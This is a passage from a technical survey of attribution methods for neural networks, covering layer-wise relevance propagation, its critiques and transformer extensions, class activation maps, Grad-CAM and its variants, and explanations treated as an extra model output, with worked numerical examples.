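| (0, 0) | 6 | −3 | Basic |
| (1, 1) | 3 | 0 | α = 1, β = 0 |
| (2, 2) | 0 | 3 | None of the above |

Each of the three divisions adds up to 3, and the last assigns the whole amount to the pixel that lowers h1. Nothing in the expansion favors one root over another.

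Sixt and Landgraf (2022), in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, prove a general version of this objection. If the roots stay fixed when a layer's input changes slightly, the method reduces to a form of gradient times input. If the roots may change with the input, they can be chosen to justify any explanation. The expansion is also valid only if the root lies in the same linear region as the input, where the gradient is constant. The usual shortcut for computing the roots does not enforce this, and in a small network Sixt and Landgraf found many inputs whose roots lay outside the region. They also point out that Shapley values follow uniquely from four axioms, while deep Taylor decomposition has no comparable foundation. Some of the propagation rules could be derived from deep Taylor decomposition, but this does not establish that their maps are faithful.

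### Clever Hans and the horse photographs

The best-known success of LRP is the discovery of the source tag in the horse photographs. *Analyzing Classifiers* (Bach, Montavon and colleagues, 2015) reported it first. Lapuschkin and colleagues included it in a larger study and named such behaviour after Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer's reactions.

Test results had not revealed the problem. The older model, a Fisher vector classifier, had an average precision of 80.45% on "horse", close to the neural network's 81.60%. Its average over all 20 classes was much lower than the network's, at 59.99% against 72.12%. The Fisher vector classifier has no neurons in the usual sense, so the researchers adapted LRP to it. They passed relevance from the score to descriptions of small image patches, then spread each patch's relevance evenly over its pixels. They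 used ε = 100, although this breaks conservation, because the resulting maps did best in a test that disturbed the most relevant regions first.

To confirm what the maps suggested, Lapuschkin and colleagues cut and pasted the tag and also compared horse photographs with and without it. The Fisher vector model recognised a much larger share of the tagged photographs, while the tag made little difference to the neural network.

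Looking through heatmaps one by one is slow, so the team also developed spectral relevance analysis, or SpRAy. It computes a relevance map for every image of a class, shrinks the maps to a common size such as 20 by 20, and groups similar ones. In the Fisher vector model's maps for horse images, it found four groups: horses with riders, tags in upright photographs, tags in wide photographs, and hurdles or other riding equipment.

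SpRAy also exposed a fault in the neural network that people had missed when they inspected its maps for all 20 classes. The researchers had made the training images square by repeating the pixels along the images' borders. In photographs of aeroplanes, this often produced smooth strips of sky, which the network had learned to treat as evidence for "aeroplane". Replacing these strips with random noise lowered the aeroplane score more than any other change the team tried. Adding borders in a suitable plain colour to photographs of other things raised the aeroplane score.

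In another experiment, Lapuschkin and colleagues trained six networks to play the video game Breakout, in which a ball knocks bricks out of a wall. After about 40 rounds of training, the networks began digging tunnels through the sides of the wall so that the ball would bounce behind it. Relevance on the tunnels rose as this strategy developed. The gradient maps showed nothing there, and they highlighted the area around the ball more than the ball itself. Gradient maps measure sensitivity, so they showed where moving the ball would change the network's output most.

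### Rules that lose track of the class

A relevance map should change when it explains a different class. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) show in *When Explanations Lie* that many maps barely change. When they set α = 1 and β = 0 in the propagation rule, their VGG-16 maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were almost identical for the same photograph.

The cause is mathematical. Moving relevance down one layer amounts to multiplying it by a matrix, and with α = 1 and β = 0 that matrix has no negative entries. Suppose each step sends 70% of the first unit's relevance to the first unit below and 30% to the second, and splits the second unit's relevance 40% to 60%. One class starts with all its relevance on the first unit and another with all of it on the second:

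| Steps down | Class A | Class B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 1 | (0.70, 0.30) | (0.40, 0.60) |
| 2 | (0.61, 0.39) | (0.52, 0.48) |
| 5 | (0.572, 0.428) | (0.570, 0.430) |

Each step mixes the relevance again, and after five steps almost nothing remains of the original difference. Sixt and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a long product of such matrices approaches a matrix of rank one, which turns every starting vector into a multiple of the same vector. Programs usually rescale a map before drawing it, which removes differences in the size of the multiple too. The later layers can therefore hardly affect the map, even though they determine which class the model predicts.

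The team tested this on 200 images with VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a small six-layer network. For the affected methods, maps for the correct class and a randomly chosen class had a similarity close to 1, where 1 means identical. The similarity was between 0.4 and 0.8 for the other methods. The common setting α = 2 and β = 1 failed, even though its matrices can contain negative entries. Much larger values of α and β avoided the problem but gave noisy maps. Deconvolution and guided backpropagation failed for a somewhat different reason. The basic rule passed, as expected from its equivalence with gradient times input, and so did DeepLIFT, which lets positive and negative relevance influence each other.

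This result is relevant to the Clever Hans study, which used α = 2 and the matching β in every layer to make the neural network's maps. The finding about aeroplane borders still holds, because changing the borders changed the network's output. Without such a test, a map of this kind would be much weaker evidence.

Developers of LRP had already noticed that some rules were insensitive to the class, and their main remedy is to combine rules. Kohlbrenner and colleagues reported in 2019 that maps depended more on the class when the basic rule was used in the fully connected layers and the alpha-beta rule in the convolutional ones. When Sixt and colleagues tested this combination in VGG-16, the maps did respond to the later layers, but mostly whole regions became stronger or weaker, with little change in the details within them. In ResNet-50 the convergence remained. Gu and colleagues had proposed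 subtracting a map for all other classes from the map for the chosen class. This removes what the maps have in common, but the relevance still converges as it passes back through the layers.

Arras and colleagues defended the method in 2022 with a study in which deep Taylor maps did not appear to have these faults. Sixt and Landgraf repeated the study and concluded that it mainly showed how hard it is to judge explanations by experiment. The gamma rule is less clearly affected, because a moderate γ leaves some matrix entries negative and the rank-one theorem then does not apply. However, the failure of α = 2 shows that a few negative entries do not always prevent the problem.

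*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) instead interprets such maps as showing the input information that the network uses, rather than scoring each input's importance. That may be enough for some tasks. Sixt and colleagues give the example of signs of Alzheimer's disease in brain scans, where small local features can be sufficient and there is little conflicting evidence.

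### Relevance in transformers

Transformers are the networks behind today's language models and many newer image classifiers. They process tokens, which are pieces of text or patches of an image. Two of their operations do not fit the basic rule.

In an attention layer, each token takes in a weighted mixture of values from other tokens. The network computes the weights from the tokens, so both the weights and the values depend on the input. If a weight of 0.5 multiplies a value of 4, the result is 2. Gradient times input assigns 2 to the weight and 2 to the value, for a total of 4, which is twice the actual result. Normalisation layers cause the opposite problem. They divide the activations by a measure of their overall size, so doubling every activation leaves the output unchanged. For each output, gradient times input therefore adds up to zero over the layer's inputs, and the relevance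 vanishes.

Early adaptations covered only part of the network. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) used LRP to rank attention heads, the parallel units within an attention layer, but did not continue to the input. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) notes that early versions used LRP rules only inside the attention blocks and left out the fully connected blocks between them.

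AttnLRP, which Achtibat and colleagues published in 2024, has rules for the whole network:

- Where attention weights multiply values, each factor gets half of the relevance. In the example above, the weight and the value each get 1.
- Normalisation layers pass relevance through unchanged, as if the number they divide by were a constant.
- The softmax that produces the attention weights gets a first-order Taylor expansion. If xᵢ is an attention score, sᵢ the resulting weight and Rᵢ the relevance of that weight, the score receives xᵢ·(Rᵢ − sᵢ·ΣR), where ΣR is the total relevance of all the weights.
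- Ordinary weighted sums use the epsilon rule, and activation functions that act on one number at a time leave relevance unchanged.

*Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) expresses an efficient version of the method as the input times a modified gradient. A program can therefore run an ordinary backward pass and change only the steps at the activation functions, attention layers and normalisation layers. The paper applies the method to forecasting models and averages the absolute relevance over many examples to estimate how much each input matters overall.

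Other recent work uses relevance as a component of a larger method. *CRANE* (2026) passes it back to individual neurons in multilingual language models to find those that matter for a particular language. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) aims to reduce false statements by models that handle both images and text. It computes the relevance of each token while the model is running, using rules from AttnLRP.

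LRP has been laborious to program because each new kind of layer needs its own rule. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) addresses this with DynamicLRP, which works on the record of operations that software already keeps for computing gradients. The program goes backwards through this record and normally processes an operation once all the relevance from the operations that use its output has arrived. If it has to postpone a step, it stores the necessary calculations as a "promise" to complete later.

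The propagation rules for transformers are still changing. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) argues that earlier versions neglected the relevance of a token's position, which transformers represent separately from its content. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) compares relevance with the effect of removing one input at a time and finds that the two can differ, as they do for the toy network's first pixel.

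## Class activation maps and Grad-CAM

Class activation mapping, or CAM, stops at the last feature maps, whereas gradient maps and relevance propagation trace the score back to the pixels. CAM combines the feature maps into one coarse grid and stretches it over the photograph. These maps are a convenient place to stop because they respond to recognisable parts of objects and still record roughly where those parts are, information that fully connected layers lose.

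### How CAM divides the score

CAM requires a network that ends in global average pooling and one linear layer. If Aₖ is the k-th of the last feature maps and wₖ is a class's weight for that map, the class score is

S = Σₖ wₖ · (mean of Aₖ)

A mean is a sum over all positions divided by their number, Z. Swapping the order of the two sums gives

S = (1/Z) · Σ over positions (Σₖ wₖ · Aₖ at that position)

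The expression in brackets gives one number for each position, and the grid of these numbers is the class activation map. The mean of this map is exactly the score. CAM needs no backward pass, because the weights are already in the last layer.

Suppose a network has two feature maps with four positions each, and a class has weights of 2 and −1:

| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right | Mean |
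|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A₁ | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A₂ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| CAM, 2·A₁ − A₂ | 8 | 0 | 0 | −4 | 1 |

The score is 2·1 − 1·1 = 1, which is also the mean of the map. The top left corner raises the class score and the bottom right corner lowers it.

Zhou and colleagues removed the fully connected layers from several well-known networks, added a convolutional layer with 1,024 filters followed by average pooling, and retrained the networks on 1.3 million ImageNet photographs. The error rate for the top-ranked label rose from 31.2% to 33.4% for VGGnet and from 42.6% to 51.1% for AlexNet. Adding two more convolutional layers to AlexNet reduced its error rate to 44.9%. A map made this way explains the altered network, which may use the image differently from the original.

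To locate objects, Zhou and colleagues kept the positions above 20% of the map's maximum and drew a box around the largest connected region. On ImageNet's localisation test with five guesses per image, their altered GoogLeNet had an error of 42.9%, compared with 46.4% for Simonyan's gradient maps. Special rules for choosing the five boxes lowered the error to 37.1%. A GoogLeNet trained with hand-drawn boxes had an error of 26.7%.

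The type of pooling also affected the maps. Replacing average pooling with max pooling hardly changed the classification error, but it raised the localisation error on the validation images from 43.0% to 45.3%. With average pooling, every part of an object that the network recognises adds to the score, so training encourages the network to find them all, whereas max pooling counts only the strongest part.

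### Replacing the weights with gradients

For networks without this ending, Grad-CAM derives the weights from gradients:

1. Run the classifier and keep the feature maps of one convolutional layer, normally the last.
2. Compute the gradient of the class score with respect to every value in those feature maps.
3. Average the gradient over all positions of each feature map. This average is the map's weight: αₖ = (1/Z) · Σ over positions ∂S/∂Aₖ.
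4. Add up the weighted feature maps and set negative values to zero: ReLU(Σₖ αₖ · Aₖ).
5. Enlarge the result to the size of the photograph.

In the example above, raising any one value in A₁ by 1 raises the mean of A₁ by 1/4 and the score by 2/4. The gradient is therefore 0.5 at all four positions of A₁, and −0.25 at all four positions of A₂. Averaging these gradients over the positions in each map gives α₁ = 0.5 and α₂ = −0.25. The weighted sum is 2 in the top left corner and −1 in the bottom right, and the ReLU sets the −1 to 0.

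The CAM had 8 in the top left corner, which is four times as much. The factor is the number of positions, and Selvaraju and colleagues prove that this holds for every network with the ending that CAM requires. The factor disappears when a program rescales each map to its own maximum before drawing it, so the two methods draw the same picture apart from the negative values.

Removing the ReLU raised Selvaraju and colleagues' localisation error with one guess from 59.7% to 75.0%, because the maps then also covered objects of other classes. The ReLU also deletes all evidence against the class, so the team reverses the sign of the gradients to show that evidence. In the example, this leaves a single value of 1 in the bottom right corner.

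Grad-CAM works for any output that has a gradient, such as a word in a caption or the answer to a question. Selvaraju and colleagues asked a model for the colour of a fire hydrant with a red body and a yellow cap. The map for the answer "red" covered the lower part of the hydrant, and the map for "yellow" covered the cap.

A coarse map can show where a cat is without showing what makes it a "tiger cat". Guided Grad-CAM adds detail by multiplying the enlarged Grad-CAM map, pixel by pixel, by a guided backpropagation map. For "tiger cat", the result shows stripes, pointed ears and eyes. Only the coarse map makes the result specific to the class. The fine detail comes from guided backpropagation, which tends to recover the image regardless of the network's decision. Stripes in a Guided Grad-CAM picture are therefore weak evidence that the network relied on them.

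### The original experiments

Selvaraju and colleagues first measured localisation on ImageNet, using VGG-16 and boxes drawn around the area above 15% of each map's maximum:

| Method | Localisation error, one guess | Localisation error, five guesses | Classification error, one guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient map | 61.1% | 51.5% | 30.4% |
| CAM, after retraining | 57.2% | 45.1% | 33.4% |
| Grad-CAM | 56.5% | 46.4% | 30.4% |

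Grad-CAM was about as good as CAM, without the loss of classification accuracy.

Two later experiments with people used Guided Grad-CAM rather than the plain map. In the first, 43 online workers saw visualisations of photographs that contained two kinds of object and had to say which kind each visualisation depicted. They were right 61.2% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM and 44.4% of the time with guided backpropagation alone. Guessing would be right about half the time, so even the better result was modest.

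The second experiment, on trust, compared VGG-16 with the less accurate AlexNet, using only photographs that both had classified correctly. The 54 workers saw one visualisation from each network and rated which network seemed more reliable, on a scale from −2 to 2. VGG-16 received an average of 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM and 1.00 with guided backpropagation. The workers could thus pick out the more accurate network without seeing it make fewer mistakes. However, guided backpropagation alone produced most of this effect, and the experiment covered only one pair of networks.

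To check faithfulness, the team compared the maps with occlusion on 2,510 photographs. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orderings and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.168 for guided backpropagation, so even Grad-CAM agreed only weakly with occlusion.

The maps also helped Selvaraju and colleagues find a fault in a classifier that told doctors from nurses, which they had trained on the top 250 image search results for each. The classifier did well on other search results but reached only 82% accuracy on a more balanced test set. Grad-CAM maps showed that it was using faces and hairstyles. In the search results, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After the team added female doctors and male nurses to the training set, accuracy rose to 90%.

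In another test, the team made imperceptible changes to a photograph of a dog and a cat so that VGG-16 assigned "airliner" a probability above 0.9999. The Grad-CAM maps for "boxer" and "tiger cat" still highlighted the animals, although both classes now had probabilities close to zero. Selvaraju and colleagues present this as evidence that Grad-CAM is robust. It also shows that a class can have a convincing map even when the network assigns it a very low probability. Rescaling each map to its own maximum hides how strong the evidence is.

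### Where averaging fails

When a network ends in average pooling, the gradient is the same at every position of a feature map, so averaging it loses nothing. Other networks can treat positions differently. Suppose a network has one feature map and a linear layer with a separate weight for each position:

| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature map | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
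| Weight, which is also the gradient | −1 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Contribution to the score | −3 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Grad-CAM | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The score is −3 + 5 = 2. The average gradient is (−1 + 5 + 0 + 0)/4 = 1, so Grad-CAM returns the feature map unchanged. Its brightest position is the top left corner, where the activation lowers the score from 5 to 2.

Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, describe this fault and remove the averaging step. HiResCAM multiplies each activation by its own gradient and only then adds up the feature maps:

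HiResCAM = Σₖ (∂S/∂Aₖ · Aₖ), position by position

In the example this gives −3 and 5, which add up to the score. The formula is gradient times input, with the last feature maps as the input.

Draelos and Carin prove that HiResCAM highlights exactly the positions that raise the class score when the network ends in a single fully connected layer and the map comes from the last convolutional layer. The score is then a sum of weights times activations, plus a constant that is the same for every image. The gradient of this sum is just the weights, so the map consists of the same terms that the network adds up.

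The guarantee does not cover networks with several fully connected layers, such as VGG-16 with its three. The ReLUs between those layers can switch on or off when an activation changes, so the gradient may not reflect the effect of removing that activation, as happened with the toy network's first pixel. Draelos and Carin knew of no gradient method that gives class-specific maps with such a guarantee for every convolutional network and layer.

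A comparison of HiResCAM and Grad-CAM on PASCAL photographs used two networks that met the conditions. HiResCAM's maps matched the true contributions exactly for every class, as the proof guarantees. The experimental finding is that Grad-CAM's maps differed from the contributions for all 20 classes.

Although Grad-CAM was the less faithful method, its maps were more plausible. Forty-two online workers compared pairs of maps for 250 combinations of image and class, without knowing which method had produced each map. For most classes, they more often judged Grad-CAM's highlights to be bigger, smoother and more focused on the object. Grad-CAM's maps also overlapped slightly better with hand-drawn outlines of the objects, scoring 31.8% for one of the networks, against 29.1% for the other method.

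Draelos and Carin conclude that explanations must not be judged by how well they overlap with the object. If a network recognises trains by their tracks, a faithful map will highlight the tracks and overlap poorly with the train. In chest scans, they found cases where Grad-CAM highlighted the heart and body wall for a lung abnormality, while HiResCAM showed that the network had used the lungs.

Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, built a network for which part of the correct explanation is known in advance. They modified VGG-16 so that its last feature maps had 14 rows, and permanently set all the weights leading from the bottom nine to zero. As a result, the lowest 54 of the image's 224 pixel rows, or 24% of the image, had no influence on any class score. The right class was still among the network's five highest-scoring classes for 87.0%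 of validation images, compared with 90.4% without the zeroing.

The team tested it on 100 images that each showed two animals of the same kind, one in the part visible to the network and one in the part hidden from it. On average, about 23% of a Grad-CAM map's intensity, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared values, lay in the hidden part. The figure was about 22% on a second set of 100 images, made with an image generator. HiResCAM highlighted nothing in the hidden part on either set.

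### From a coarse grid to a photograph

The same experiment revealed a different error in HiResCAM. Its enlarged map was blank over the lowest 61% of the image, although only the lowest 24% could not affect the network's score. The pixels in between could still affect it through the top five rows of the feature maps, because each value in a late feature map depends on a wide area of the photograph. Enlarging the map places that value over only a small part of that area.

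A grid of 14 by 14 positions has one value for every 16 by 16 block of pixels in a 224 by 224 image. According to *F-CAM* (2021), common networks shrink the image by a factor of up to 32, which leaves only 7 by 7 positions. Thin objects can disappear at this resolution. Selvaraju and colleagues used Grad-CAM maps to help train a program that outlines objects, and in one photograph the maps missed the bicycles.

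Programs usually enlarge the grid by bilinear interpolation, which fills in values between neighbouring positions. If a row of the grid holds 2 and 0, stretching it to four pixels gives 2, 1.5, 0.5 and 0. The 0.5 lies over a position where the original map had no evidence. *F-CAM* points out that interpolation also ignores the colours and textures that mark an object's edges. The smooth outline of a typical Grad-CAM picture therefore comes from the enlargement and does not show which edges the network used.

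Spreading values to neighbouring pixels doesn't correct for the wide image areas that influence them either. *FAME* (2026) examined a 7 by 7 feature map in the network ResNet-101 and found that the image areas influencing its positions varied in size and were not confined to the pixels underneath. In face recognition networks, a shallow design tied each position to a fairly fixed local area, while deeper designs combined information from across the face. This also limits HiResCAM's guarantee, which holds for positions in the last feature maps. A reader who attributes a bright spot to the pixels under it is further assuming that those pixels produced the value at that position.

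Several papers try to improve this step. *Extending Class Activation Mapping Using Gaussian Receptive Field* (2020) computes each pixel's value from the whole grid, with weights that follow a bell curve, so that distant positions can contribute. This brings the map closer to the way pixels influence the grid but doesn't add detail. *F-CAM* trains a decoder to produce a full-size map, and *FeatUp* (2024) enlarges the features from 14 by 14 to 224 by 224 before computing the CAM. Both report better results on their tests, but the extra detail comes from a trained component outside the classifier, so its faithfulness needs a separate check.

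Taking the map from an earlier layer gives a finer grid, but Selvaraju and colleagues found that localisation got steadily worse at earlier layers, which respond to simpler local patterns. The choice of layer also complicates comparisons between methods, because if Grad-CAM at the last layer does better than a gradient map at the pixels, the difference may be due mostly to the layer rather than the formula. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) addresses this by measuring localisation for each method at the input and at every convolutional layer.

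### Later variants

*Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues, 2026) reviews 57 papers on CAM methods. Most of the methods change one part of the same basic formula, a weighted sum of feature maps usually followed by a ReLU. The review also finds that papers use different procedures to measure faithfulness, localisation and compute requirements, so there is no single ranking of the methods.

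Many variants change the weights. *Score-CAM* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) shows an example in which the feature map with the largest Grad-CAM weight raised the class score least when only the area it highlighted remained visible. Score-CAM measures this effect directly by enlarging each feature map, rescaling it to values between 0 and 1, multiplying the photograph by it and running the classifier on the result. Feature maps that produce higher class scores get larger weights.

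In a test on 2,000 photographs, Wang and colleagues used the map to help choose which half of each image's pixels to keep. Confidence in the class fell by an average of 31.5% with Score-CAM and 47.8% with Grad-CAM. The test probably favours Score-CAM, because it resembles the procedure Score-CAM uses to set its weights. Score-CAM is also much slower than Grad-CAM, because it needs a forward pass for every feature map, and the last convolutional layer of VGG-16 has 512 feature maps.

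Better weights do not fix the fault that HiResCAM addresses, because each feature map still has a single weight for all its positions. Ablation-CAM, for instance, computes a feature map's weight by removing the map and dividing the fall in the score by the original score. In the example with activations of 3 and 1, the score falls from 2 to 0, so the weight is 1 and Ablation-CAM produces the same misleading map as Grad-CAM. In tests on Taimeskhanov and colleagues' network, whose output does not depend on part of the image, Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM each placed about a fifth of their intensity in that part.

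A second option is to keep the formula but change the score it explains. Zhang, Gu and colleagues (2025) noticed in *Finer-CAM* that Grad-CAM maps for two similar birds, the blue grosbeak and the grandala, were almost identical. Both species have blue bodies, which raise both scores, and they differ mainly in wing colour. Finer-CAM therefore explains the difference between two scores, S_c − γ·S_d, where d is a class similar to c and γ sets the strength of the comparison. Each feature map's weight becomes its α for class c minus γ times its α for class d.

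Suppose one feature map responds to the blue body and another to the wings. Their weights are 3 and 1 for the grosbeak, and 3 and 0 for the grandala. Grad-CAM for the grosbeak uses 3 and 1, so the body dominates the map. With γ = 0.6, the paper's default, the weights become 1.2 and 1. With γ = 1, they become 0 and 1, so only the wings remain. The resulting map helps answer questions such as "Why husky and not shih-tzu?"

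Zhang and colleagues compared Finer-CAM with Grad-CAM on bird photographs. They masked the 5% of pixels with the highest values in each map and measured how much confidence in the true class fell relative to the most similar class. They designed this measure to reward maps that separate similar classes. The relative fall was 0.192 with Finer-CAM and 0.174 with Grad-CAM. On a standard measure, which tracks only the true class, the two methods were nearly equal.

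Other variants extend the method to new types of model. Transformers have no convolutional feature maps, but their image tokens can be treated as positions in a grid. *Diffusion-CAM* (Zuo, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies this to diffusion language models that also take images. Such a model starts with a masked answer and fills in its words in parallel over several steps, while most language models write one word at a time. Diffusion-CAM uses a step at which the model's internal state still contains all the image tokens. In LaViDa, one of these models, this is true only of the first step. The method takes gradients of the final answer's scores with respect to the image features at that step, averages them over positions and applies the Grad-CAM formula.

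Zuo and colleagues found the resulting maps noisy and added four clean-up stages. One smooths the map, another smooths only its weaker areas, a third dims whatever appears to be background, and the last subtracts activity linked to repeated words such as "a" and "the". Diffusion-CAM scores better than earlier methods in an evaluation that includes overlap with labelled objects and contrast between object and background. But dimming the background raises these scores even if the model did use the background. The results show that the maps are cleaner and more plausible, but they are poor evidence that the maps are "faithful", the word used in the paper's subtitle.

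A heatmap that highlights a bird's beak doesn't show whether the beak's shape, colour or texture mattered. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TextCAM*, translate the CAM weights into words using CLIP, a separate model that represents images and text in the same numerical space. For each feature map, they collect the training images that activate it most and least, and find the direction in CLIP's space that best separates the two groups. They then add up these directions, using the CAM weights and the strength of each feature map in the image being explained, and select a few words that lie close to the total.

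One test of TextCAM used computer-generated pictures of red and blue cubes and balls, with two classifiers that shared the same feature maps. One classifier recognised shape and the other colour. For a picture of a red ball, the two Grad-CAM heatmaps were nearly identical, because both covered the ball. TextCAM returned "ball" for the shape classifier and "red" for the colour classifier. It chose from a list of only six words, all shapes or colours, and it cannot name a property that is missing from its list.

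## Treating an explanation as an extra output of the model

A classifier f takes an image x and returns its class scores, f(x). To make an explanation part of the output, a developer enlarges the classifier into a model F that returns a pair:

F(x) = (f(x), e(x))

Here e(x) is the explanation, for example a heatmap for the highest-scoring class. If the explanation is gradient times input, the enlarged toy network returns the same score as before, 6, and also the map (8, −2) for the input (2, 1).

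"Extended output" is a convenient description of this pair, not an established term, and similar proposals go by different names. The closest is "self-explaining AI", which Elton (2020) uses in *Self-explaining AI as an alternative to interpretable AI* for systems that give both a decision and an explanation of it. He traces the idea to the expert systems of the 1980s. Gilpin and colleagues use "explanation-producing systems" for networks designed to make their own behaviour easier to interpret.

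### Computed, taught and amortised explanations

The proposals differ mainly in where e(x) comes from. A computed explanation is the result of applying a fixed formula to a trained model, with no further training. Saliency maps, relevance propagation, CAM and Grad-CAM all produce computed explanations.

A taught explanation comes from a model trained on explanations written by people. Elton discusses two networks that diagnose nodules, small growths in the lung, from scans. Clinicians had labelled each nodule as cancerous or not and rated visual attributes such as its roundness and the spikiness of its edge. The networks learned to predict both the diagnosis and the ratings, and their developers presented the predicted ratings as an explanation of the diagnosis.

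An amortised explanation comes from a network trained to replace a slow computation or search with a single pass. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) does this for a model that handles images and text. During training, a program removes random groups of image regions and measures how much the model's confidence changes. A small estimator learns to predict these changes from the model's attention patterns. After training, the estimator can score the regions without running the model again.

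In *Learn to Rank*, Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026) train an explainer without example maps. They reward it if the class probability falls quickly when the highest-ranked pixels are removed from the image, and rises quickly when those pixels are added to a blank one. The trained explainer produces a map in one forward pass. The computation has moved to training, which has to be repeated for every new classifier.

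### Earlier accounts of a second output

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) observes that a model conveys information most obviously through its outputs, but that another procedure may extract more. He compares a bare prediction to a PhD advisor naming one conference when a student asks where to submit a paper. The advice may be good, but the student can't combine it with what she already knows. Lipton sums up post-hoc explanation in the question "what else can the model tell me?" and distinguishes it from transparency, which is about how the model works. For instance, a diagnosis system that points to similar past cases may help a doctor without revealing how it works.

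In *What Does Explainable AI Really Mean?*, Doran, Schulz and Besold (2017) call a system interpretable if a user can study how it maps inputs to outputs mathematically. They call it comprehensible if it emits symbols, such as words or pictures, along with its output. A comprehensible system can still be a black box. In their example, the symbols stand for objects in a picture, and the user connects them by recognising that the objects are often seen together in a factory. A user with different background knowledge might connect them differently. They conclude that comprehensible systems help users form explanations but do not provide them. To provide one, a system would also need a reasoning component that connects the symbols to the decision.

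A classifier that returns a heatmap is comprehensible in this sense. The heatmaps for the horse photographs marked only a corner, and people had to work out that the source tag there was responsible for the classification.

Wolf, Galanti and Hazan (2019), in *A Formal Approach to Explainability*, describe the second output mathematically. They write the explanation as g(x, h(x)), a function of the input x and the label h(x) that the model gives it, and define two properties that it should have:

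- Validity: someone can recover the model's label from the explanation, with at most a small error.
- Completeness: whatever information in the input is independent of the explanation does not allow anyone to predict the label well.

They prove that a valid explanation is also complete. Suppose a model gives two labels equally often, and the explanation reveals the right one 99% of the time. If any other information from the input shares at most 0.01 bits with the explanation, then by their formula, predictions of the label from that information alone will be wrong at least 34% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

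Both properties are too easy to satisfy. An explanation that only repeats the label is perfectly valid, and therefore complete. The gradient of a linear classifier comes close to this, because the gradient for a class is that class's list of weights. The map therefore reveals the label but is the same for every image that receives it.

In *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations*, Besold and Uckelman (2018) illustrate the problem with a bank customer who asks why she was refused a loan and is told that the algorithm's output was "no". That may be a reason for the refusal, but it doesn't help her understand how the decision came about. They argue that a reason becomes an explanation only if it is relevant to the purpose of the question, lets the listener act in a more informed way, and is at least approximately true.

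Wolf and colleagues also prove that two images have similar gradient maps if their activations in some layer are similar and the derivatives of those activations are similar too. The proof assumes that the network's gradient changes smoothly, which is not true of ReLU networks.

### The methods as additions to a network

Every computed method can be written as an addition to the classifier. These additions reuse the classifier's weights, so they have no new parameters to train.

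CAM needs the smallest change. The original network averages each feature map and then applies the class weights. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Complementary Learning for Weakly Supervised Object Localization*, prove that applying the weights before averaging gives the same result. A 1×1 convolution applies the weights by combining the values of all the feature maps at each position, ignoring neighbouring positions. In the earlier example with weights of 2 and −1, this layer outputs the class activation map: 8, 0, 0 and −4. The forward pass therefore produces the map without a separate step. *Object-Extent Pooling for Weakly Supervised Single-Shot Localization* (2017) likewise describes CAM as a convolutional layer with a 1×1 kernel and one channel per class.

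The other methods add more:

| Method | What is added | Passes for one map | Quantity reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAM | A 1×1 convolution that uses the last layer's weights | One forward | Contribution of each position in the last feature maps |
| Simonyan's saliency map | A derivative calculation down to the pixels | One forward, one backward | Sensitivity to each pixel |
| Integrated gradients | A baseline and a loop over points on the path | 20 to 300 forward and backward | Contribution of each pixel relative to the baseline |
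| Layer-wise relevance propagation | A backward pass with altered rules | One forward, one backward | Share of the score credited to each pixel |
| Grad-CAM | A derivative calculation down to the last feature maps, then a weighted sum | One forward, one partial backward | Feature maps weighted by their average sensitivity |
| Occlusion | A loop that covers one region at a time | One forward for the original and one for each region | Fall in the score |

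Unlike the other maps, CAM's map is a step in computing the prediction, because the rearranged network averages the map to get the score. A developer could delete the other maps without affecting any prediction.

The last column of the table shows why labelling an output simply "explanation" is not enough. For the toy network at (2, 1), the methods assigned values between 4 and 8 to the first pixel and disagreed about the sign of the second pixel's value, so a user needs to know which formula produced the numbers.

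### An extra output in practice

OpenVINO, Intel's software for running trained networks, has a toolkit whose "white-box" mode adds an explanation to the model as an extra output. It does this by inserting a branch into the network, usually after the last convolutional layer. In the PyTorch version, the modified model returns "prediction", which holds the class scores, and "saliency_map", which holds a small map for each class. The original outputs do not change, so existing programs can still use the model.

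The toolkit uses no gradients, because deployed networks are often in a compiled form that is not set up for backward passes. Its default method, Recipro-CAM, keeps the feature-map values at one position, sets all the others to zero and runs the rest of the network. The resulting score for a class becomes the saliency map's value at that position. A 7 by 7 grid requires 49 partial runs.

In the CAM example, keeping only the top left corner gives a score of 2, and keeping only the bottom right gives −1. These scores are the CAM map's values divided by four, the number of positions. In a network with more layers after the feature maps, Recipro-CAM can miss effects that depend on several positions together, because it tests each position alone.

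The toolkit also has a "black-box" mode, which leaves the network as it is and repeatedly changes the image. For a classifier, this takes between 120 and 10,000 full runs per image. The white-box branch adds little computation to the prediction, so it is practical to return a map with every prediction.

### The argument for calling a map an output

These examples suggest a short argument:

1. A post-hoc map is a fixed function of the classifier's weights, the image and the chosen class.
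2. A developer can attach any such function to the classifier without changing its predictions.
3. The map can therefore be an output of the enlarged model.

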